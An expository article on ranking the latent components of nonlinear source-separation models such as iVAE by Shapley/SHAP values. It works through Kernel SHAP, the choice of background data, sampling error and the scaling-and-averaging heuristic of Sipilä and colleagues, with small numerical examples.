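# Ranking latent components with Shapley values

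## Latent components, mixing functions and the need for a ranking

A latent component is an unmeasured variable that a statistical model learns from data. Scientists look for latent components when they suspect that a few separate processes lie behind many measurements. In an example from Hyvärinen (2013), *Independent component analysis*, an electrode on the scalp picks up a weighted sum of the activity of many brain areas. Similarly, a microphone in a busy room picks up several sound sources at once. The quantities of interest are the individual signals, which nobody recorded separately.

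A fitted model may have five such components or seventeen. An analyst who wants to interpret them, plot them or drop some of them needs to know which ones matter most, but not every model ranks them. One way to rank them is to use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the payout of a joint effort among the participants. Here the participants are the latent components, and the payout is the data that the model produces from them.

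### The mixing function

Each observation involves two lists of numbers. The observed variables, x = (x₁, …, x_S), are the measurements: the concentrations of various chemical elements in a soil sample, for instance. The latent components, z = (z₁, …, z_P), are the hidden values behind them. A mixing function f produces the measurements from the components:

x = f(z)

An unmixing function q recovers the components from the measurements, z = q(x). The problem is called blind source separation because the analyst has only x and must estimate everything else from it. *Towards interpretable Cryo-EM* gives the example of several people speaking independently in a public space with an equal number of microphones. Each microphone records a different mixture of the voices, and the task is to recover the separate speeches while knowing almost nothing about the speakers.

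In linear blind source separation the mixing function is a matrix multiplication, x = Az. The mixing matrix A has one row for each observed variable and one column for each component, and its entries are the weights with which the components enter the variables. Take two of each:

x₁ = 3z₁ + z₂

x₂ = z₁ − 2z₂

Suppose the two components are independent and each has a variance of one. The variance of x₁ is then 3² + 1² = 10, of which z₁ supplies nine tenths. The variance of x₂ is 1² + 2² = 5, and here z₁ supplies only a fifth. Adding up the squares in each column gives 10 for z₁ and 5 for z₂, so z₁ carries two thirds of the total variance. Anyone who has A can do this sum. (Fixing the variances at one matters, because doubling z₁ and halving its column in A would leave x exactly as it was.)

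### Methods with and without an order

Principal component analysis, the oldest and most familiar way of reducing many variables to a few, ranks its components without a separate calculation. *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes* describes how the method chooses the first component to have the largest possible variance, and each later component to capture as much of the remaining variance as possible. These variances are the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix, so sorting the eigenvalues from largest to smallest ranks the components.

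*Multivariate Characterization of Gait Variability Under Simulated Ship Roll Motion* is a typical case. It applies principal component analysis to 28 features describing how people's walking varies on a rolling surface. The first component explained 53.4% of the variance, and the next four explained 8.5%, 7.1%, 5.2% and 3.9%. The researchers had decided beforehand to keep enough components to explain 75%, so they kept these five, which together explained 78.1%. The variances from the fit determined the ranking and, with the 75% threshold, the number of components kept.

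Directions of large variance need not correspond to the processes that produced the data. *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka, 2023) illustrates this with four linearly mixed signals, which independent component analysis recovers but principal component analysis does not.

Independent component analysis looks for components that are statistically independent of one another and whose distributions are not Gaussian (bell-shaped). Neither property ranks the components. If two components are swapped along with the matching columns of A, the model fits the data exactly as well as before. Hyvärinen therefore lists the order of the components, along with their signs and scales, as undetermined by the model. The algorithms return components in random order, so a researcher who runs one several times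 has to match up the results by hand or with a further procedure. This is a minor problem when the mixing is linear, because the researcher can use the matrix A to put the components in order.

Autoencoders are harder to deal with. An autoencoder is a neural network with two parts, an encoder that compresses each observation into a short list of numbers and a decoder that approximately rebuilds the observation from that list. Training adjusts both parts to minimize the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the original and the rebuilt data. The encoder estimates the unmixing function, and the decoder estimates the mixing function.

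*Autoencoder Node Saliency* (Fan, 2017) compares autoencoders with principal component analysis. When a linear autoencoder with m hidden nodes is trained on squared error, its weight vectors span the same space as the first m principal components. But the individual vectors need not be orthogonal or point along the directions of largest variance, and they come with no equivalent of eigenvalues. This is because the reconstruction error depends on the whole code. If the encoder mixes its hidden values in a reversible way and the decoder undoes the mixing, the error stays the same. Minimizing the error therefore does not determine how much each hidden node contributes to the reconstruction.

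### From autoencoders to iVAE

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, turns the autoencoder into a probability model. For each observation, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every latent component. The model samples each component from the resulting distribution and passes the samples to the decoder. Training maximizes a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data. One term of the bound measures reconstruction accuracy, and another penalizes differences between the encoder's distributions and a prior, which is the distribution assumed for the components before any data are observed. Under the usual prior, the components are independent Gaussians with variance one.

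That prior is convenient, but it leaves the components ambiguous, which Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) explain with a rotation in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. Draws from two independent standard Gaussians form a round cloud when plotted. Rotating the cloud changes the points' coordinates but not their distribution, and a decoder can undo the rotation as its first step. Two VAEs can therefore match the data equally well while disagreeing about what the components are. Hyvärinen and colleagues conclude that a plain VAE is better seen as a nonlinear version of principal component analysis, which can find a good low-dimensional surface in the data but doesn't guarantee that any single component means something.

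A plain VAE is not identifiable. A model is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines its latent components, apart from harmless changes such as their order and scale. If two fitted versions of an identifiable model produce the same data distribution, they must have the same latent components, apart from those changes.

The identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE) of Khemakhem and colleagues achieves identifiability by using an auxiliary variable u observed alongside the data, such as a time index, a class label, or the previous points in a time series. The model assumes that the components are independent given u and that the distribution of each component changes with u.

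For example, suppose one component varies a lot in the north of a map and little in the south, while another does the reverse. Rotating the pair would produce two blends that are correlated in the north and correlated with the opposite sign in the south. Requiring independence in every region therefore rules out the rotation.

iVAE differs from a VAE in two ways. The encoder receives u as well as x, and a third neural network, the auxiliary function, takes u and outputs the mean and variance that each component should have at that value of u. The decoder still maps components to measurements and serves as the estimate of f. iVAE recovers the true components (up to order, sign and scale when they are Gaussian) only if their variances change enough with u, and only in the limit of unlimited data.

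The ranking procedure comes from *Nonlinear blind source separation exploiting spatial nonstationarity* (*Information Sciences*, 2024; preprint 2023), in which Sipilä, Nordhausen and Taskinen adapted iVAE to measurements taken at many locations. They divided the map into squares and used u to record which square each sample came from.

Later versions use other information. *Modelling Multivariate Spatio-Temporal Data with Identifiable Variational Autoencoders* (Sipilä, De Iaco and colleagues, 2024) builds u from both place and time, and fits models with fewer components than observed variables. *Identifiable Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders for Nonlinear and Nonstationary Spatio-Temporal Blind Source Separation* (Sipilä, Nordhausen and Taskinen, 2025) adds earlier observations from the same place.

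### No coefficients to read

An analyst who has fitted an iVAE has components but no matrix A. With linear mixing, as Sipilä and colleagues note in their 2024 paper on spatial data, contributions are easy to inspect through the matrices. No such tool was available for a nonlinear f, and they set out to provide one.

The decoder's weights cannot serve as the coefficients of a mixing matrix, because hardly any of them links one component to one measured variable. The decoder in the 2024 paper has three hidden layers of 128 units. For the paper's soil data, which have 17 dimensions after preprocessing, a fully connected network of that shape has about 37,000 weights, while a 17-by-17 mixing matrix has 289 entries. A weight in the first layer connects a component to a hidden unit, whose output is then combined with those of the other units in two more hidden layers.

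A smaller network would have the same problem. The mixing function x₁ = z₁z₂ has no hidden layers, yet a small change in z₁ changes x₁ by ten times as much when z₂ is 10 and not at all when z₂ is 0. To express the effect of z₁ on x₁ as a single number, someone has to decide which values of z₁ and z₂ to average over, and how to divide an effect that the two components produce only together. Ranking components through any nonlinear function requires both decisions, even if they are left implicit.

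The procedure also needs an estimate of the mixing function f, because it feeds component values into that estimate and measures the output. It therefore works for iVAE, which has a decoder, and for a linear method, where f is multiplication by A. It does not work for time-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Morioka published in 2016, because that method estimates only the unmixing function. Time-contrastive learning cuts a time series into segments and trains a neural network to tell which segment each data point came from. To do that well, the network must learn how the distributions of the hidden sources change between segments. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that, under suitable conditions, the independent components can be recovered from the network's learned features.

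In the 2024 spatial paper, Sipilä and colleagues adapted time-contrastive learning to squares on a map and included it in their simulations, alongside iVAE and two linear methods. They left it out of the comparison on real soil samples because it gave them no estimate of f, which they needed to score its components and to turn predicted components back into predicted concentrations of chemical elements. The omission is therefore not evidence that its components were poor. Time-contrastive learning did do badly in the simulations, but the preprint attributes this mostly to simulation settings that did not suit it. One could train a second network to map its components back to the measurements and rank them through that, but the scores would then depend on both networks.

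Sipilä and colleagues also run the calculation on the unmixing function of their iVAE. This shows which measured elements the encoder relies on when it computes a given component, but it doesn't help rank the components either, because a component could depend heavily on one element and still contribute little to the data as a whole.

Such a score is still needed. *XVAE-WMT* (2026), which separates heart sounds from lung sounds in a single recording, also trains a variational autoencoder first and then uses Shapley-based scores to pick the latent dimensions most strongly associated with each source.

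The scores in both cases are based on SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP treats the inputs of a model as players and the model's output at one observation as the payout. The SHAP value of an input is its share of the difference between that output and the average output. SHAP handles one output at a time, but a mixing function has one output for each observed variable, so Sipilä, Nordhausen and Taskinen added a method, which they call heuristic, for combining the results into one ranking. For each observed variable, they compute the SHAP values of every latent component over a sample of observations and average the absolute values for each component. They divide these averages by their sum, so that the components' shares in that variable add to one. They then average each component's shares over all the observed variables and sort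 the components by the result.

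## Computing Shapley values for one output of a mixing function

SHAP values come from a cooperative game, in which every group of players has a payoff. Here the players are the latent components at one observation, with values z₁, …, z_P. The payoff of the full group is a single output of the decoder, f(z), such as the predicted concentration of iron in one soil sample.

A group of players is a coalition. Here a coalition C is a set of components whose values are known, while the rest are treated as unknown. The value function v(C) says what the output counts as in that situation. Given v, the Shapley value of component i is

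φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (P − |C| − 1)! / P! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions C that do not contain i, and |C| is the number of components in C.

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of C come before component i if the components become known one at a time in random order. The second is the change in the payoff when i joins the coalition. A Shapley value is therefore the average change a component makes over all possible orders. Herren and Hahn (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, write out the case of three players. The first player can join an empty coalition (weight 1/3), either of the other two alone (1/6 each) or both together (1/3).

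The formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms, which Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2021), in *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models*, list as follows:

- Efficiency: the values of all players add up to the payoff of the full coalition minus the payoff of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every coalition get equal values.
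- Dummy: a player that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of other games, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) derive the same formula from a different set of conditions in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. One condition, consistency, requires that an input's value not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much to every coalition as it did before.

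These results show how to divide the payoff once v is fixed, but not how to choose v. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, warn against confusing axioms about the game with axioms about the model. A component that the decoder's formula doesn't use gets a score of zero under one common choice of v but can get a large score under another.

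### Filling in the unknown components

A decoder with five inputs cannot run on three of them, so something has to stand in for the unknown components. The interventional value function takes the replacements from background data, a sample of observations with known component values. For each background observation, the procedure keeps the components in C at their actual values, copies the others from the background observation and runs the decoder. It then averages the outputs:

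v(C) = average over the background of f(z_C, Z_rest)

The value of the empty coalition is the average output over the whole background. By the efficiency axiom, the SHAP values at an observation therefore add up to its output minus that average.

The conditional value function is v(C) = E[f(Z) | Z_C = z_C]. It also averages over the unknown components, but weights their values by how likely they are given the known ones. If two components tend to be high together and the first is known to be high, the conditional version fills in mostly high values for the second. The interventional version fills in high and low values as often as they occur in the background.

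The choice can matter a lot. For example, suppose f = 3z₁, where z₁ and z₂ are Gaussian with mean zero, variance one and a correlation of 0.8. At z = (1, 2), the interventional SHAP values are 3 for z₁ and 0 for z₂. Under the conditional version, knowing that z₂ is 2 raises the expected value of z₁ to 1.6, which raises the expected output to 4.8. The SHAP values are then 0.6 for z₁ and 2.4 for z₂, even though z₂ does not appear in the function.

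Chen and colleagues cite a real case of the same effect. A mortality risk model did not use body mass index, but conditional Shapley values still gave the index high importance because it is correlated with inputs such as arm circumference and blood pressure.

Researchers disagree about which version is better. Olsen and colleagues argue that assuming independence can produce incorrect explanations when inputs are dependent, and they train a variational autoencoder to estimate the conditional distributions. Chen and colleagues defend the conditional version for showing what information the inputs carry about the output, and the interventional version for describing the function itself. The interventional version seems the better fit for a ranking that replaces the coefficients of a mixing matrix, because such a ranking describes the function. However, it requires the decoder to process combinations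 of values that may never occur in the data, which can hide a component's influence.

The interventional version is also much easier to compute. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) say it is more common in practice because conditional distributions are hard to sample from. With continuous inputs, almost no observations match the known values exactly. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which perhaps only one person in a dataset has.

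Sipilä and colleagues define SHAP values with the conditional expectation in their paper on soil data. They then explain that in practice one uses the interventional version, which averages the function's outputs over background data while holding the known values fixed. Lundberg and Lee also define SHAP values through conditional expectations, then offer independence of the inputs as an assumption that simplifies the calculation. The two value functions agree if the components are independent, because knowing one component then gives no information about the others.

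iVAE assumes that the components are independent only given the auxiliary variable u, but the background data pool observations from all values of u. Suppose two components both average 1 in the northern half of a map and −1 in the southern half, and vary independently around those averages with a variance of 1. They are uncorrelated within each half, but if both halves have equally many observations, their correlation over the whole map is 0.5. The two value functions can then give different SHAP values even though iVAE's assumption holds exactly.

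### An example with an interaction

Take one of the linear outputs from the introduction, 3z₁ + z₂, and add a product term:

f = 3z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂

Suppose the components are independent with mean zero, and the observation is z = (1, 2). Then an unknown component contributes zero on average, and so does any product that contains it.

| Known components | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
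| z₁ | 3 + 0 + 0 | 3 |
| z₂ | 0 + 2 + 0 | 2 |
| z₁ and z₂ | 3 + 2 + 2 | 7 |

There are two possible orders. If z₁ comes first, it raises the value from 0 to 3. If it comes second, it raises the value from 2 to 7. These increases of 3 and 5 average to 4, which is the SHAP value of z₁. For z₂, the increases are 2 and 4, so its SHAP value is 3. The two SHAP values add up to 7, as efficiency requires.

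The terms 3z₁ and z₂ contribute 3 and 2 on their own. The product contributes another 2, which the formula splits equally between z₁ and z₂. Herren and Hahn connect SHAP with the functional ANOVA decomposition, which breaks a function into separate effects of single inputs, pairs, triples and larger groups. With independent inputs, a component's SHAP value is its own effect plus half of each pair effect that includes it, a third of each triple effect, and so on.

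For f = z₁z₂ with independent zero-mean components, v is zero unless both components are known, so each component gets z₁z₂/2 at every observation. Their average absolute SHAP values are therefore identical, even if z₁ has a variance of 100 and z₂ a variance of 0.01. The variances do not show which component matters more, because dividing z₁ by ten and multiplying z₂ by ten would make both variances 1 without changing the product.

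The equality depends on the means being zero, though, and the means used in the calculation come from the background data. If z₂ in the first function averages 1 in the background instead of 0, the four values become 1, 5, 2 and 7, and the SHAP values are 4.5 for z₁ and 1.5 for z₂. The SHAP value of z₁ is now three times that of z₂, instead of a third larger, even though the function and the observation have not changed.

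### Linear functions

If the function is linear, the background matters only through its means. Let f = b + a₁z₁ + … + a_P z_P, where the a's are coefficients and b is a constant. In v(C), each known component contributes aⱼzⱼ and each unknown one contributes aⱼ times its background mean. When component i joins a coalition, aᵢzᵢ replaces aᵢE[zᵢ], whichever components are already there. The change is the same in every order, so it is also the average:

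φᵢ = aᵢ(zᵢ − E[zᵢ])

For a linear mixing function, a component's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. This holds for interventional SHAP values even if the components are dependent. Lundberg and Lee give the same formula with the intercept b as the base value, but that base value is correct only when the inputs have mean zero. In general, the base value is the average output, which is b plus the sum of each coefficient times its component's mean.

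Subtracting the mean also keeps the scores from depending on an arbitrary choice of origin. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. They compare each person with an input of all zeros. Being male has a score of zero if the data code male as 0, and −10 if they code male as 1, although the two models make identical predictions. With the mean as the reference, both codings give the same score. This is useful for latent components, which have no natural zero because a decoder can absorb any constant shift in them.

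### Kernel SHAP

The Shapley formula requires the value of every coalition, and P components form 2^P coalitions. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the calculation into a regression that can run on a sample of coalitions. It builds on LIME, an older method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it. LIME uses rule-of-thumb regression weights, whereas Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make the regression return Shapley values.

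Each coalition is one data point in the regression. The response is v(C), and the predictors are P indicators that equal 1 for known components and 0 for unknown ones. Kernel SHAP chooses the coefficients φ₀, φ₁, …, φ_P that minimize

Σ π(C) × [ v(C) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢ ]²

where the outer sum runs over coalitions and the inner sum over the components in C. The weight π(C), called the Shapley kernel, is

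π(C) = (P − 1) / [ (P choose |C|) × |C| × (P − |C|) ]

Small and large coalitions have the most weight. With five components, a coalition of one or four has a weight of 0.2, while a coalition of two or three has a weight of about 0.067. For the empty and full coalitions, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that software handles these two as exact constraints. φ₀ must equal v of the empty coalition, and all the coefficients, including φ₀, must add up to v of the full one.

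In the interaction example, the regression gives the same SHAP values as before. The two single-component coalitions have equal weights and values of 3 and 2, and the constraints are φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 7. Since 3 and 2 add up to 5, the least-squares solution splits the remaining 2 equally, which gives φ₁ = 4 and φ₂ = 3.

The objective in the preprint by Sipilä and colleagues has a plus sign before the sum of SHAP values, where the standard form has a minus. This looks like a misprint. Taken literally, it would reverse the sign of every SHAP value but not change the ranking, which uses absolute values.

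Fitting the regression to all coalitions gives the exact Shapley values but saves no decoder evaluations. Using a sample of coalitions reduces the number of evaluations but can introduce error. *Shapley Values* (2025), a study of sampling methods for Kernel SHAP, points out that if the value function is linear in the indicators, the estimate is exact once the sample contains enough different coalitions to determine the coefficients. Sampling error therefore comes from interactions between components, which a linear mixing function does not have.

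### Model-agnostic and model-specific methods

Kernel SHAP is model-agnostic, which means that it only feeds inputs to a function and records the outputs, without using weights, gradients or other internal details. Sipilä and colleagues could therefore apply it to the decoder and a further calculation combined. For the soil data, the decoder's 17 outputs are log-ratios that are hard to interpret, so the researchers converted them into 18 variables, one per chemical element, and scored the components on those.

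Model-specific methods use the structure of the function to save time. Linear SHAP applies the closed formula above. For models built from decision trees, Interventional TreeSHAP uses the branches of the trees to calculate exact values for a given background. In a table of 24 algorithms, Chen and colleagues mark both methods as free of bias and random variation.

The choice is harder for a decoder because it is a neural network. DeepSHAP passes contributions backward through the network layer by layer. It is fast and gives the same result every time, but Chen and colleagues list it as biased. Lundberg and Lee explain that the rules it builds on replace the nonlinear parts of the network with linear approximations. This is a serious limitation for measuring contributions through a nonlinear function. Kernel SHAP makes no such approximation, but its results vary from run to run when it samples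 coalitions.

### The cost of exact values

An exact calculation runs the decoder once for every combination of a coalition and a background observation. Sipilä and colleagues used five components and 500 background observations in their study of Italian weather. Five components form 32 coalitions, so exact values take 32 × 500 = 16,000 decoder evaluations per observation explained. The soil study had 200 background observations and 17 components, which form 131,072 coalitions, so exact values take about 26 million evaluations per observation explained. Each added component doubles the number of evaluations.

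One run of the decoder produces all outputs, so a program that stores the results can reuse them for every measured variable. It still has to repeat the work for each observation, and explaining all 2,107 soil samples exactly would take about 55 billion evaluations. For comparison, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that took about 24 hours on a data-center graphics processor. It explained 9,000 predictions with 100 background observations and 1,024 coalitions each, or about 0.9 billion evaluations. The models and hardware differ, so this is only a rough guide to how long the soil data would take.

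Sampling 1,024 of the 131,072 coalitions would reduce the number of evaluations to about 205,000 per soil sample, but the regression would then use less than 1% of the coalitions. The weather data has only 32 coalitions, so all of them can be evaluated without sampling. The choice of background is then the only approximation in calculating the SHAP values for that data.

### Choosing the background data

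Evaluating every coalition gives exact Shapley values for a given background, but those values depend on the background chosen. Hwang and colleagues therefore treat the background as part of the quantity they estimate.

In the weather study, Sipilä and colleagues picked 500 background observations at random. In the soil study, they picked 200 locations one at a time, each as far as possible from those already chosen, to make the background as representative of the whole dataset as possible.

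Random selection gives unbiased estimates of the coalition values, as Chen and colleagues note. But it can leave out unusual observations, a risk that *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) raises about backgrounds of 100 random points. Selection by distance covers the map more evenly, so if some regions have few samples, those regions make up a larger share of the background than of the dataset. Because the SHAP calculation gives every background observation the same weight, the average output that the SHAP values start from is then no longer the average over the data. The difference should be small if the samples already cover the map evenly. Selection by distance also uses distance on the map rather than between component values, so it too could miss a rare soil type in a small area.

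The linear formula shows roughly how large these errors are. For a Gaussian component with a standard deviation of one, the average of |zᵢ − E[zᵢ]| is about 0.80 when the background mean is correct. If the background mean is off by one standard deviation, the average rises to about 1.17, which inflates the component's score by 46%. A background that overrepresents unusual regions could cause such a large error, but random selection is very unlikely to. With 200 random observations, the background mean is typically off by about 0.07 standard deviations, and the score changes by well under 1%. Nonlinear functions can be more sensitive because the background also affects interactions.

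Hwang and colleagues measured that sensitivity for single predictions. They trained several kinds of models on four tabular datasets and recalculated the SHAP values five times with different backgrounds of 100 observations. For one neural network on a large credit dataset, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs. The likely cause is the changing backgrounds rather than the sampling of coalitions, because the dataset's ten features form 1,024 coalitions, exactly as many as the researchers allowed. For the same kind of network on two smaller datasets, the most important feature stayed the same in 96–97% of the runs.

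Better ways of choosing the background helped only partly. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024) proposes selecting a small set of observations whose distribution closely matches the full dataset's. In Hwang and colleagues' test on the credit data, this reduced the share of comparisons in which the leading features differed from 42.9% to 32.0%.

Hwang and colleagues also tested k-means, which replaces the data with the centers of clusters. Repeated runs agreed much more closely, but their results often differed from those obtained with the full background. For a decision tree on the credit data, the three leading features differed substantially from the full-background result in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random selection. Selection by distance, which they did not test, can also return nearly the same background every time, so agreement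 between runs would not show that the background represents the data.

### Sampling error in rankings

A ranking of components averages SHAP values over many observations, which should make it more stable than a ranking for a single prediction. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) compares overall rankings based on 50, 100 and 300 explained observations with a reference based on up to 600, and finds them already stable at the small sample sizes. But if all observations share one background, averaging over more of them does not remove the errors in that background. In the linear case, a background mean that is too low shifts a component's SHAP value by the same amount for every observation.

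Errors in the values affect the order only if they are large compared with the gaps between components. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to select text for a language model, makes this precise for estimates from random orderings of the players. One part of the error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of orderings. The other comes from errors in the value function itself, which more orderings do not reduce. For a decoder, a poorly chosen background would cause this second type of error.

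On this bound, halving the gap between the K-th player's value and the next quadruples the number of orderings needed to identify the true top K players. In the soil study, the three highest average scaled values are 0.192, 0.189 and 0.094. If the same rule holds for these averages, showing which of the first two components ranks higher would take on the order of a thousand times as many samples as showing that both rank above the rest.

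The order of the lowest-ranked components is even harder to establish. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) compares sampled Shapley values with exact ones in games where the players are classifiers that vote together. Sampling usually recovered the ranking well, but in some cases the rank correlation with the exact values was below 0.3. Some relative errors were also sizable, which the paper attributes to how small the values are, since sampling methods need very large samples to estimate tiny values accurately. Four of the 17 soil components have the same average scaled value to three decimals, 0.004, so their order probably means nothing.

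An analyst who needs only the leading components can draw more samples for those whose order is uncertain. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) presents two algorithms that keep sampling until the top K features are correct with a chosen probability. One, StableSHAP, stops sampling a feature early if it is clearly ahead. In one example, marital status led by a wide margin and needed only the initial 100 samples. The other uses Kernel SHAP and gave more stable rankings, but it did not always finish.

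In 2025, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote that no known results bounded how closely Kernel SHAP approximates the true SHAP values. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) gives bounds on part of the error for Kernel SHAP and for Leverage SHAP, a variant that samples coalitions differently. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) notes that both methods converge to the true values as the sample grows to include every coalition. It also describes newer estimators that replace the linear regression with more flexible models, such as tree ensembles, which can capture interactions that a linear model misses. One of these estimators, RegressionMSR, also corrects for the fitted model's remaining error.

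Confidence intervals for the averaged scores are also recent. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that no method existed for constructing them for the mean absolute SHAP value, despite its wide use, and aims to provide one. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) proves that its estimates of a conditional importance measure are approximately normal in large samples, and describes corrections for comparing many features at once. Both papers deal with directly observed features. Latent components are estimates from a fitted model, so an interval that treats them as known data would leave out part of the uncertainty.

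Repeating the whole analysis is a cruder way to include that part. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting how SHAP rankings vary over repeated runs, and they tested the effects of changing the background and retraining the model. Changing the background generally altered the explanations more on their two larger datasets, while retraining usually had the larger effect on the two smaller ones, which had 392 and 988 observations.

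## Scaling and averaging the values into one ranking

SHAP gives every component a separate value for every output at every observation. The soil model has 17 components and 18 outputs, so explaining all 2,107 samples would produce about 645,000 values. Sipilä and colleagues reduce these to one score per component using Algorithm 1 in their paper on spatial data.

### Algorithm 1

Let φ(s, i, j) be the SHAP value of component i for output s at observation j, with S outputs, P components and n observations. The procedure outlined in the introduction then takes five steps:

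1. For each output and component, average the SHAP values over the observations, ignoring their signs. This is the mean absolute SHAP value, m(s, i) = (1/n) Σⱼ |φ(s, i, j)|.
2. Divide it by the sum over all components for the same output. This is the scaled value, w(s, i) = m(s, i) / Σₖ m(s, k).
3. Store the scaled values in a matrix V, with one row per output and one column per component.
4. Average each column. This is the average scaled value of component i, (1/S) Σₛ w(s, i).
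5. Sort the components from the highest average to the lowest.

Each row of V sums to one, and so do the averages. If all P components contributed equally, each would score 1/P, which is 0.2 in a model with five components and 0.059 in one with 17. A score of 0.1 is therefore low in the first model and high in the second.

The printed algorithm has a few slips that could mislead anyone who programs it. Its loop over outputs uses the index i but selects output k, although k counts the inputs. In the accompanying text, the rows of V correspond to the inputs, but dividing a row by its sum gives shares of an output only if the rows correspond to the outputs. The preprint's formula for the mean absolute SHAP value also sums over the wrong index. The journal version by Sipilä, Nordhausen and Taskinen (2024) corrects that formula but keeps the other two slips. The researchers add sorting, which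 is not part of the algorithm, when they interpret the soil data.

The values are scaled because outputs can differ in their distributions and scales. A mean absolute SHAP value has the units of its output, so a value of 2 is an average shift of two degrees for temperature and two metres per second for wind speed. Adding these values would make little sense. Scaling turns both into shares and gives every output the same weight.

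The procedure is heuristic because the Shapley axioms justify the individual values φ(s, i, j) but don't determine how to combine them across observations or outputs. A component that no output uses still scores zero under the interventional version. But efficiency has no counterpart in the final scores, which add up to one only because of the division in step 2.

### An example with two outputs

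Consider a linear mixing function with two outputs:

x₁ = 3z₁ + z₂

x₂ = 0.1z₁ + 0.3z₂

Suppose both components lie the same distance d from their means on average. Then each component's mean absolute SHAP value is d times the absolute value of its coefficient, by the formula for linear functions.

| Output | m for z₁ | m for z₂ | Scaled value of z₁ | Scaled value of z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3d | d | 0.75 | 0.25 |
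| x₂ | 0.1d | 0.3d | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Average | | | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The components tie, but without the scaling, z₁ would lead by 3.1d to 1.3d. For independent components with a variance of one, adding up the squared coefficients, as in the introduction, gives z₁ a larger lead of 9.01 to 1.09.

The variance of x₁ is 10 and that of x₂ is 0.1, so x₁ accounts for 99% of the total variance. But both variables have the same weight in the average scaled values. Shrinking the coefficients of x₂ to 0.001 and 0.003 would not change its row.

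A decoder output can vary little for two reasons. The measured variable may itself vary little in the chosen units, in which case scaling does what Sipilä and colleagues intend. Or the decoder may have failed to learn a variable that varies a lot. Its output then stays close to the average, and its small SHAP values may mostly reflect noise in the fit. Dividing by their sum gives them the same weight as the values for a well-reconstructed variable. Standardizing the measurements before training does not prevent this, because the problem is in the decoder's output. If an output is exactly constant, step 2 divides zero by zero, and Algorithm 1 has no rule for this.

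One remedy is to divide each mean absolute SHAP value by the standard deviation of the measured variable instead. Suppose the decoder reproduces x₁ fully but only 0.1 of the measured x₂'s variance of 1. After this division, z₁ receives 63% of the summed values and z₂ receives 37%. The units cancel, and the poorly reconstructed variable has less influence.

### What the steps discard

Taking absolute values removes the direction of an effect, so a component that raises both iron and silicon can have the same scores as one that raises iron and lowers silicon. This or a similar step is necessary because the signed SHAP values of a linear function average to zero when the background data has the same means as the observations being explained.

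Averaging over observations can obscure components that have a strong effect in only a few of them. A component that equals 10 in one sample out of a hundred and 0 in the rest has a standard deviation of about 1, the same as a standard Gaussian component. But its average distance from its mean is about 0.20, against 0.80 for the Gaussian. If both have the same coefficient in a linear function, its mean absolute SHAP value is about a quarter of the Gaussian's. A geochemist looking for pollution at a few sites might still care about this component more than any other.

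Scaling hides how much each output varies, and averaging over the outputs hides whether a component contributes to one output or many. In Sipilä and colleagues' weather study, one component has a scaled value of 0.798 for wind speed and at most 0.045 for each of the other six variables, for an average of 0.139. A component with a scaled value of 0.139 for all seven variables would have the same average, although an analyst would interpret it very differently.

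Sipilä and colleagues write that a component with a high average explains a high proportion of the original variables, while one with a low average has little impact on most of them. Their wording allows for a low-average component that matters a lot to one variable, as the wind component does, but a reader who sees only the ranking could easily miss this. A component that fully accounts for one output and has no effect on the others scores 1/S, which is 0.143 with seven outputs and 0.056 with 18. In the soil model, such a component would therefore fall just below the even share of 0.059.

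A component's scaled value can differ from the share of variance it explains, because variance depends on squared effects. In the example, z₁ has a scaled value of 0.75 for x₁ but explains 90% of x₁'s variance. This difference can reverse a ranking even if all outputs have equal weight. One case has three outputs, x₁ = z₁, x₂ = z₁ + 2z₂ and x₃ = z₁ − 2z₂, with independent and equally spread components. The scaled values of z₁ are 1, 1/3 and 1/3, which average to 0.56 and rank it first, but its shares of the variance are 1, 1/5 and 1/5, which average to 0.47 and rank it second.

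### Weighting the outputs by variance

Steps 4 and 5 would work just as well with unequal weights c(s) that add up to one. The score of component i would then be Σₛ c(s) w(s, i). Algorithm 1 sets every weight to 1/S. Adding up the unscaled values is equivalent to weighting each output by its total mean absolute SHAP value, which is 4d for x₁ and 0.4d for x₂ in the first example.

The same choice arises whenever someone summarizes a model with many outputs. Scikit-learn's `r2_score`, a Python function that measures prediction accuracy, can return a separate score for each output, an average with equal weights (the default), or an average weighted by each output's variance.

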